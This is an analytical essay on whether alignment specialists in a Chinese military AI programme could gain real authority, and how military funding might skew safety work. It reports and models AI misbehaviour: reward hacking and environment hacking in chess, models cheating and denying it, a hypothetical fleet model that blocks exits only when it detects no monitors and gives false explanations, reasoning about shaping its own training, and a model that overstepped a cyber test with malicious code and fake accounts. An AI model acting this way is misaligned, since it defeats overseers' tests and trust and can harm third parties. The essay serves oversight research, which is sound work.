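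The civilian and military communities do meet. In July 2026 CnAISDA held a closed-door discussion of frontier AI and critical infrastructure, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). CISS, whose glossary group included retired PLA officers, was one of the co-hosts. AsiaOne describes the dialogue between CISS and Brookings as helping to inform official discussions. Contacts like these give specialists some influence but do not let anyone inspect a model.

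The supply of specialists is growing. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) cites a count by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, of 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Most of the research groups are at universities, but companies also have specialists. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* from October 2026 mention a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's work on reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing its task. The reconnaissance drone that avoided recall orders to collect more points had the same fault. If the state took control of such a company, it would also gain the company's safety staff.

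It is less certain whether they would stay. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* points out that DeepSeek did not join the safety commitments that other Chinese developers renewed in 2025, so its management may not give safety staff much say even now. Many leading researchers also depend on foreign colleagues. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia, for example, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A researcher who joined a secret programme would gain computing power but could no longer publish freely. Foreign colleagues might also have to stop working with them, since the Pentagon no longer funds basic research that involves an institution on its list.

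### Zeroing: how Chinese rocket engineers could ground a rocket

China has given engineers authority in a military programme before. In 1962 the Party set up a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai to direct the nuclear weapons effort, with enough rank to make ministries hand over people and materials. Zhou's rule for the work was to be serious and conscientious, thorough and careful, steady and reliable, and to let nothing go wrong (严肃认真、周到细致、稳妥可靠、万无一失). A failure could have been disastrous in October 1966, when China fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across its own north-west.

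The last four characters literally mean "in ten thousand, not one loss". The engineers had to find and remove the causes of failure one by one, because they could not have carried out the roughly 30,000 successful launches needed to show that reliability by counting.

The space programme turned this habit into a formal procedure in the 1990s, during a run of launch failures. The worst came on 15 February 1996, when a Long March 3B rocket veered off course seconds after lift-off and crashed near the launch site at Xichang, killing six people by the official count. The state space corporation's procedure is called zeroing (归零), because it aims to reduce the number of unexplained faults to zero. It has five technical requirements, and a neural network would meet some of them much more easily than others:

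| Requirement | For a rocket | For a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the fault | Find the part that failed | Find the training data, reward or internal feature responsible |
| Explain the mechanism | Show how the part caused the crash | Often possible only in part |
| Reproduce the fault | Make the part fail the same way on the ground | Easy with a saved input and model, unless the model behaves differently in tests |
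| Correct it | Change the part and repeat the test | Retraining may remove the fault but can change other behaviour |
| Apply the lesson elsewhere | Check other rockets that use the part | Check every system built on the same model |

Five more requirements cover management, including who was responsible and which rules need to change. The procedure later became the basis of an international standard for space systems.

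Long March rockets then completed 75 launches in a row without a failure, from October 1996 to April 2009. If one launch in ten had still been failing, the chance of such a run would have been about one in 2,700 (0.9⁷⁵). The corporation tightened other quality rules in the same years, so zeroing explains only part of the improvement.

The 1996 investigation also shows why outside review matters. Chinese engineers first concentrated on a broken connection in one part of the guidance platform. A committee of Western engineers, formed to reassure insurers, pointed them to a different part, where they eventually found the fault. The American satellite maker Loral, whose staff had led the committee, later paid to settle US charges that this help was an unlicensed export. A military AI programme could not expect foreigners to check its work, so any second opinion would have to come from inside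 China.

Suppose investigators apply zeroing to a ship classifier that missed 40 of 50 disguised warships. They suspect that it treats stacked containers as proof of a freighter. When they erase the containers from the 50 images, the misses fall from 40 to six. When they paste containers onto 50 images of warships that the classifier had recognised, it misses 37 of them. The investigators can therefore show that containers caused most of the errors without understanding every weight. But six misses remain unexplained, and a strict reading of the rule would keep the classifier out of service until somebody explained those too.

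Language models can be harder to investigate because they usually choose their words partly at random. If a planning model gives a disastrous answer once in 200 runs, investigators need about 600 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it again. If a log recorded the random numbers, one run would usually be enough, so a programme that intended to use zeroing would have to start keeping such logs before anything went wrong. *Artificial Intelligence Resilience* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese review of how AI systems withstand attacks and recover from them, found that existing evaluations lacked real scenarios. It called for realistic and reproducible evaluations, which zeroing would also require.

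The procedure would not work at all on a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Investigators would run the model 600 times in the laboratory, see no failures, and record the fault as fixed.

Zeroing, the rule that a system must stay grounded until somebody explains why it failed, could do more for alignment specialists than a speech could. Whoever can explain the failure gains power over the schedule. In an AI programme, that would be the people who can trace an error to a training reward or an internal feature, and a manager in a hurry would have good reason to fund them. But the manager could also ask the Central Military Commission to exempt AI from the rule, arguing correctly that nobody can fully explain a neural network.

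The comparison with rockets has another weakness. A rocket crash is obvious, and no officer can report it as a success. But a planning model biased towards what generals want to hear seems to work well until there is a war, so it might never trigger an investigation.

### Two American precedents

The US military has paid for research on the same worry. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran an explainable-AI programme from 2017 to 2021 because soldiers could not know when to trust an opaque machine. It funded university and company teams to build systems that explained their decisions, and it tested the explanations on users. David Gunning, who set up the programme, and his colleagues reported in 2021 that people preferred systems with explanations, and that explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. They also found that the effort of interpreting an explanation could make people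 perform worse.

The teams published much of their work, so civilian researchers benefited from it. But DARPA funds research and does not decide what the armed forces deploy. Its researchers had a budget and access to their own prototypes, but no power to stop a deployment. The PLA could easily copy the American programme without giving its own researchers any more authority.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows what can happen when a developer asks for a say in how its AI is used. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation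 under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

The argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk won on appeal. This is awkward for alignment work in any country, because alignment specialists' job is to influence models, and somebody who can remove a hidden goal can also install one. Specialists on the PLA's payroll would be in a different position from Anthropic, which was an outside company that wanted to limit its customer. But security officers who already watch generals for disloyalty would surely also watch the few engineers able to change a command system's goals.

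### What real authority would require

A programme could address that suspicion by letting specialists inspect a model but not change it. They could read the weights, logs and training rewards, while a different team made any changes and both teams signed the record. Sabotage would then require people in both teams to collude. Nuclear forces take a similar precaution when they require two people to handle a weapon.

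The specialists would have to inspect the version that troops will use, after the last round of retraining and compression, because the Huawei results suggest that earlier checks may no longer apply. They would also need to see how developers trained it, or they would miss faults like the reconnaissance drone's.

The specialists' power to block a system also depends on what happens when others disagree with them. If the system goes ahead unless they can prove it unsafe, they will lose most arguments, since proof is rarely available. They would have real power if the system could not go ahead until a named superior overruled them in writing. That superior would have to be someone other than the programme's manager, whose promotion may depend on meeting the deadline.

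The specialists' own careers matter just as much. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a system has a serious hidden fault. If he blocks a sound system, it costs him a. If he approves a faulty one, it costs him b, but only if investigators trace the failure to him, which has a probability t. Blocking is the safer choice for him when:

0.1 × t × b > 0.9 × a, or b/a > 9/t

The penalty for a bad approval has to be more than 45 times the penalty for a mistaken block if investigators trace one failure in five, but only more than ten times if they trace nine in ten. Harsher punishment is therefore a poor way to make reviewers careful. Signed records and zeroing would increase the share of failures that investigators trace, and a rule protecting anyone who blocks a system in good faith would reduce the penalty for a mistaken block.

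The PLA's staged tests, and the officers it stations at suppliers, already provide part of this. Assigning someone who understands neural networks to work with one of those officers would be a small reform, but letting that person delay a system the CMC wanted by a certain date would be a much larger one.

### Would the Party allow it?

In *Red Lines*, a report for CNAS, Remler (2026) argues that China's party-state tolerates no independent centres of power, and that its AI rules are an instrument of political control and have little to do with safety as Westerners understand it. If he is right, no Chinese safety board could ever defy the Party, and the claim that the PLA would let specialists stop a system looks naive.

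But people in China can have the power to stop others without being independent. Discipline inspectors have ended the careers of many generals, using power the Party lent them for that purpose. The Party could lend an alignment team authority in the same way. The rules Remler describes also give officials access to companies' training data and model parameters, and require a security assessment before a public release, whereas the American process for evaluating frontier models remains voluntary and incomplete, according to Asia Society. The Chinese state has thus already claimed the kind of access that alignment specialists would need, though it uses that access largely for censorship.

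The alignment team might overrule a supplier, a programme manager or even a theatre command, but it could not overrule Xi. Its authority would be weakest when a fault in a model suited the leadership, for example if the model kept predicting that Taiwan would surrender quickly because its trainers had rewarded that answer.

The Party could also take the authority back. In June 1968, during the Cultural Revolution, members of a rebel faction beat to death Yao Tongbin, one of China's leading experts on missile materials. Yao had carried out Zhou's rule about reliability, which was several years old by then, but this did not protect him. After his death, Zhou ordered protection for other key scientists.

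Xi's distrust of his officers may give specialists their best chance of gaining authority. A leader who suspects that commanders send him false reports could use a team that checks what the software has learned, where its data came from and who has altered it. Such a team would report directly to the CMC, bypassing the units it inspected, as discipline inspectors do. Its members would have access and a budget, and commanders would be afraid to ignore them. But they would also be informers, so units would have reason to hide software faults from them, just as they have reason to hide broken vehicles from inspectors.

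## How military demand could narrow safety work

Safety specialists could have access to the models, a budget and the power to delay a deployment, and still work only on the wrong faults, because whoever pays them usually decides what counts as a fault. Contracts may set mission success as the only measure of performance. Research money may go to jamming, enemy deception and faulty sensors. As systems become more reliable, commanders may delegate more to them and field them sooner, and secrecy may stop outsiders from checking the results.

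### A model that recommends fleet movements

Suppose a theatre command orders a model to help it hold a stretch of water against foreign warships. Each day of a standoff, the model recommends where 30 warships should go. The developers train it on simulated standoffs and give it one point for each day its fleet holds the water. A simulation ends when the foreign ships go home, so the model earns more points for a long standoff than a short one, which nobody intended.

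In some training games the model happens to send frigates across the route that the foreign ships would take home. The foreign ships then stay longer, and the model scores 13 points on average instead of 10, so training makes it more likely to block the exit. In a simplified version, each round of training multiplies the odds of blocking by 13/10. If the model blocks in 10 percent of games at first, the odds are 1 to 9. After ten rounds they are about 1.5 to 1 (1.3¹⁰ ÷ 9), so it blocks in about 60 percent of games.

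The developers notice this and have umpires watch one game in five and deduct 20 points whenever they see the model block the exit. A model that could not tell which games the umpires were watching would gain 3 points a game from blocking but lose an average of 4 to the penalty, so it would learn to stop. But the umpires' accounts appear in the simulator's list of connected users, which the model can read. It scores best if it blocks only when the umpires are absent, which earns it an average of 2.4 extra points a game (0.8 × 3).

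### When only success counts

A military buyer could easily set a goal this narrow. The PLA's planning program War Skull has competed in wargames, where the score is the natural way to judge a program. CICC's reliability standard also includes no test of a system's goals.

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes what a capable model can do with such a goal. The research group Palisade told OpenAI's model o3 to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine it cannot beat. o3 never won a normal game, but it hacked the environment in 88 percent of its runs, such as by editing the file that stored the board. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36 percent of its 123 runs. A buyer who counted only wins would rate o3 far above a model that played fairly and lost every time.

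More recent models also cheat, including a Chinese one. The testing firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3, which the company Zhipu released for anyone to download, cheated and violated instructions, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most did not admit it when the testers asked.

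The wording of an order may also affect how deceptive a model is. In 2025 the safety lab Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in invented scenarios. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the model sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements, and that the goals in its standing instructions significantly influenced how deceptive it was. Some of those instructions were strongly worded, such as "Your only goal is X", and military orders often use similar language.

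Developers cannot yet predict which rewards will produce which habits. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 3 December 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The team included researchers from Apollo, OpenAI and Anthropic. With such a framework, the fleet model's developers might discover that the points for extra days caused the blocking, and change the points instead of punishing the model when they caught it blocking.

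A good objection to all this is that armed forces restrict how goals may be pursued more carefully than most customers do. Rules of engagement specify how close a captain may approach, when he may fire and whose permission he needs, even if a bolder move would help him win. The Party particularly fears escalation that it did not order. A contract could require the fleet model to follow the same rules, and testers could count any win that broke them as a loss.

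This would probably prevent the abuses that officers already know about. But someone would have to think of a rule about blocking an exit. The model would also have to apply the rules faithfully in games where it detected no monitoring.

### The acceptance test and the alignment review

An acceptance test would check how well the model does the job in the contract. An alignment review would add questions about what the model does when nobody is checking, what it hides, and whether it wants anything besides holding the water. The results here are invented, but they are consistent with the way the developers trained the model:

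| Stage | What testers examine | What they do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance test | Accuracy in wargames | Play 100 ten-day games against experienced officers | Wins 84 |
| Acceptance test | Speed | Allow five minutes for each plan | Takes 40 seconds |
| Acceptance test | Resistance to jamming | Remove or falsify half the radar tracks | Wins 78 of 100 |
| Acceptance test | Obedience to orders | Order a withdrawal without warning | Complies 50 times out of 50 |
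| Alignment review | Behaviour when it believes it is unobserved | Play 200 games with no fixed end, and hide the umpires' accounts in half | Blocks the exit in 2 games with the accounts visible and 31 with them hidden |
| Alignment review | Concealment | Ask why it made each blocking move, then change the conditions it cites | Cites weather or fuel, but makes the same move when they change |
| Alignment review | Goals beyond the task | Hide the accounts and offer two plans that hold the water equally well | Picks the longer standoff in 45 of 60 choices |

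The model passes the acceptance test because the umpires' accounts are visible throughout. Each game also stops after ten days, so nobody notices when foreign ships stay too long. The model obeys every order to withdraw, but no officer thinks to order it to leave the exit open. The model would behave well even in 30,000 games, enough under the usual assumptions to show a failure rate below one in 10,000, so the games would not reveal the problem. In a real standoff, a foreign captain who had decided to go home might find a frigate in his way and think it was about to attack.

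The nearest real parallel is a July 2026 test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI found no real-world harm. A test that recorded only whether the model retrieved the data would have missed this behaviour.

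In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then reproduced the evaluation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. Officers therefore could not rely on an interview with the fleet model, because it might answer that prolonging a standoff is wrong and then prolong one.

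AISI had connected the model to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI says the public does not get access to such models under these conditions. But a military might well use the same setup, since it would want a model that helps with attacks and might connect it to real networks.

Reviewers also have to convince the model that nobody is watching, which is becoming difficult. In AISI's experiments, newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. OpenAI's researchers found that models late in training sometimes reasoned so elaborately about how their answers would be scored that it was hard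 to tell whether a model thought it was being evaluated. If a fleet model suspected that the hidden accounts were a trick, it might never block the exit during the review.

Training a model to give cleaner explanations can make it conceal more of what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

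Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes two further findings from Google's safety report. Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 percent more common during the run, so the model had not started to behave better. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused their decline. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the figures may not hold elsewhere.

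This matters for the PLA because its writers often call for explainable algorithms. If officers grade the fleet model's explanations during training and give low marks to ones like "if they leave, the points stop", the model could raise its marks by changing its plan or by changing only its explanation. Changing only the explanation is often easier to learn, so a demand for explainability could produce a model that gives highly rated but untrue explanations.

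A model might also try to keep training from changing one of its goals. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, Apollo Research, October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions will shape later models. For example, it might consider that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely. OpenAI has described similar reasoning in an internal model, including cases where the model considered how training might favour one forecast over another.

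GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted, so the finding is not evidence of a Chinese model working against its developers. But the same reasoning could preserve a bad goal. The fleet model might work out that training would remove its habit of blocking exits if the umpires saw it, and so behave well in front of them. Højmark and Newman therefore want researchers to study such reasoning throughout training, and not only in the final version, which is what an acceptance test examines.

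### Money for jamming, decoys and broken sensors

Work on resistance to jamming is much more likely to be funded than work on a model's habit of blocking exits, because everyone in the command post can see when jamming blinds a radar in an exercise, while only people who look for the habit will see it. The PLA already asks for resistance to jamming in its tenders, and the PLA journals that RAND reviewed contain little about AI with goals of its own. Another year of such work might raise the fleet model's wins under jamming from 78 to 88 in 100, but the model would still block the exit in 31 of 100 unwatched games.

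Safety budgets can also fund work that mostly makes models more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how much safety benchmarks overlap with tests of general ability, such as mathematics and factual knowledge. They collected dozens of language models' scores on the general tests and used principal component analysis to combine each model's scores into one number, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then compared the models' ranking on this number with their ranking on each of many safety benchmarks.

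A rank correlation puts a figure on the match. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and n is the number of models, the correlation is:

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

It equals 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose the theatre command has five candidate fleet models, A to E, and ranks them from best (1) to worst (5):

| Ranking | A | B | C | D | E | Correlation with general ability |
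|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| Wins under jamming | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Leaves the exit open when unwatched | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −0.3 |

Five models are too few to prove anything, but the table illustrates the method. If the command counted resistance to jamming as a safety measure, it could report a large gain in safety just by buying a more capable model, even though the model's ranking for how it behaves when unwatched would not improve.

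Ren and colleagues found that scores on many popular safety benchmarks, like those on the jamming test, rose with general ability. One example was TruthfulQA, a widely used test of truthfulness. A developer could therefore present gains in general ability as progress on safety, which they called "safetywashing". Other measures did not follow this pattern. More capable models knew more that could help someone build a weapon, and they were not consistently better at resisting jailbreaks tailored to them.

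A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with general capability. A more capable fleet model would run fewer ships aground, and sailors would be safer. But the correlation suggests that this improvement would have come anyway, because buyers already pay for capability, so spending a safety budget on it adds little.

Several of the same researchers later tried to build a better test. Their 2025 benchmark, MASK, compares a model's answer to a neutral question, used to find out what it believes, with its answer under pressure to say something else. Larger models had more accurate beliefs but were not more honest about them. The models in both studies are now far out of date, but AISI found in 2026 that all five of the frontier models it tested cheated, which gives little reason to hope that models will stop misbehaving as they become more capable.

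People who favour military funding could reply that the PLA would not otherwise have spent this money on studying hidden goals in AI, so a large budget for work on jamming takes nothing away from alignment. They could also point out that the two fields overlap, and that an engineer who has spent years studying how an enemy might fool a network is well prepared to study whether AI systems deceive their users.

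Whether the money is additional depends on where the programme's staff come from. Hiring ten radar engineers would take nobody away from alignment research, but hiring ten of the few Chinese researchers who study deceptive models and putting them to work on decoys would shrink that research even as the official safety budget grew.

### Why reliable systems get more to do

A commander who gets a recommendation can check it or accept it unchecked. Suppose the staff time for a check is a loss of c, an uncaught error is a loss of L, and the model is wrong with probability p. Accepting the recommendation unchecked has the lower expected loss whenever p × L is less than c, or L is less than c/p.

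If c is 1 and the fleet model errs once in 100 recommendations, it makes sense for the commander to accept any recommended movement without checking it if an error would cause a loss of less than 100. That might cover patrol boats. If engineers reduce the error rate to one in 1,000, the limit rises to 1,000, which might cover destroyers. The expected loss from an unchecked recommendation at the limit is still 1. The commander has used the gain in reliability to delegate more important decisions.

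This would be a reasonable trade if p covered every kind of error, but testers can count only the errors that appear in tests. Suppose the model also makes a harmful recommendation once in 500 times when it believes nobody is watching. Work on reliability leaves that rate unchanged:

| | Cost of an error | Loss the commander expects | True expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 100 | 1 | 1.2 |
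| After it, with more delegation | 1,000 | 1 | 3 |
| After it, with no more delegation | 100 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Better reliability makes the commander better off unless he responds by delegating more, in which case he is worse off. He loses 0.2 per recommendation to the hidden fault on patrol boats and 2 on destroyers.

Experience with the American Patriot air-defence system partly supports this. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended more operator oversight. The system had done well against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which probably strengthened that trust. But crews have very little time to respond to missiles, so the need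 for speed may explain the automatic procedures better than the system's reliability does.

Good test results can also bring a system into service sooner. If a six-week acceptance test and a six-month alignment review start together, a command worried about a crisis will want the fleet model as soon as it passes the acceptance test. Commanders might then use it for more than four months before the reviewers report. By then they would have plans, trained staff and perhaps a successful exercise that relied on it, which would make it harder to withdraw.

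On the other hand, keeping systems unreliable would not protect anyone, because commanders who are short of time or staff will use poor software too. PLA units installed DeepSeek's models while PLA researchers were still looking for ways to stop language models from inventing facts. If the amount of delegation stays the same, a more reliable system is always safer, as the last row of the table shows. The PLA could set that amount by rule, for example by requiring an officer to check every movement of a destroyer however reliable the model had been, but the rule would be hardest to keep after the model had been right 1,000 times in a row.

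### What outsiders catch

Much of what people know about misbehaving models comes from organisations that did not build them. Apollo noticed GLM-5.3's reasoning while reading transcripts from routine evaluations, and it urged developers who find the same thing to disclose it. AISI noticed the Mythos 5 incident when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI and Anthropic each investigated and published their findings on 23 October 2026, so readers know that they disagree about the newer models. A secret programme would probably produce only one report, and few people would read it.

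Preparing material for an outside evaluator can reveal problems before the evaluator reads any of it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

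If the fleet model's developers searched their own records and missed one folder, they might never have a reason to search again. Like any supplier, they would also have a motive to withhold bad results. A report that the model blocks exits in 31 percent of unwatched games could delay the programme by a year, and classifying the report would make it easy to hide.

Secrecy has advantages, though. It makes the model harder to steal. It also protects the tests, because a published test can end up in the next model's training data, where the model may learn to recognise it. A military reviewer with the right clearance might see the weights, the training records and the logs from real operations, which is more than companies usually show to outsiders. Independent checking doesn't always need publicity, either. In the United States, the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore review each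 other's nuclear designs in secret, and each has a professional interest in finding the other's mistakes.

The PLA could copy that arrangement by giving two institutes the fleet model and rewarding each for finding faults that the other had missed. The institutes would need separate superiors, because an official in charge of both would have little reason to welcome a fault that embarrassed him. They would also need a list of what to look for, because if both tested only for jamming, both would miss other faults. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is a possible starting point, with parts on cheating, overreach, deliberate underperformance and loss of control.

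### When robustness and interpretability work would carry over

The best general reply to these worries is that military work on robustness and interpretability could help with general AI even if it was funded for other purposes, though some of it almost certainly would not. A filter that separates radar echoes from jamming could not show what a general AI is trying to do. A heat map of which part of a photograph led a classifier to label it "launcher" is also of little use for a model that makes plans over several weeks.

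Research on backdoors is more promising. An enemy's painted mark and the umpires' accounts both work as triggers that switch a network's behaviour. A program could search for small changes to the fleet model's inputs that have large effects on its recommendations. It might find that deleting one name from a list of users makes the model recommend sending three frigates across an exit. But many defences assume that the trigger is a strange pattern that someone planted. These defences would carry over to general AI only if they could also find entirely ordinary-looking triggers that training had produced by accident.

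Interpretability researchers could go further by finding the direction in the fleet model's internal state that registers whether umpires are present, removing it, and replaying the watched games. If the model then blocked the exit in about 31 of 100 games instead of two, its good conduct had depended on the umpires. This experiment has a great advantage over the alignment review because nobody has to convince the model that it is alone. It would be just as useful on a general AI that could recognize every staged test.

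For that to happen, the two systems would have to be similar in kind. Methods developed on a large language model that drafts naval plans have a fair chance of working on a more capable language model, much more than methods developed for a small sonar classifier. The methods would also have to work without anyone guessing the fault beforehand, since the fleet model's reviewers knew to look for umpires only because they had seen how the developers trained it. A more capable model might represent the same fact in a form the old method could not detect, so researchers would need to repeat their checks on each new generation.

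The results would also have to reach the people who build the general AI. If the PLA classified the method along with the fleet data, a company training a much more powerful model in the same city might never hear of it. The PLA could keep the ship positions, the plans and the model secret, and still let its researchers publish an experiment that applies the method to a harmless freight-scheduling model.
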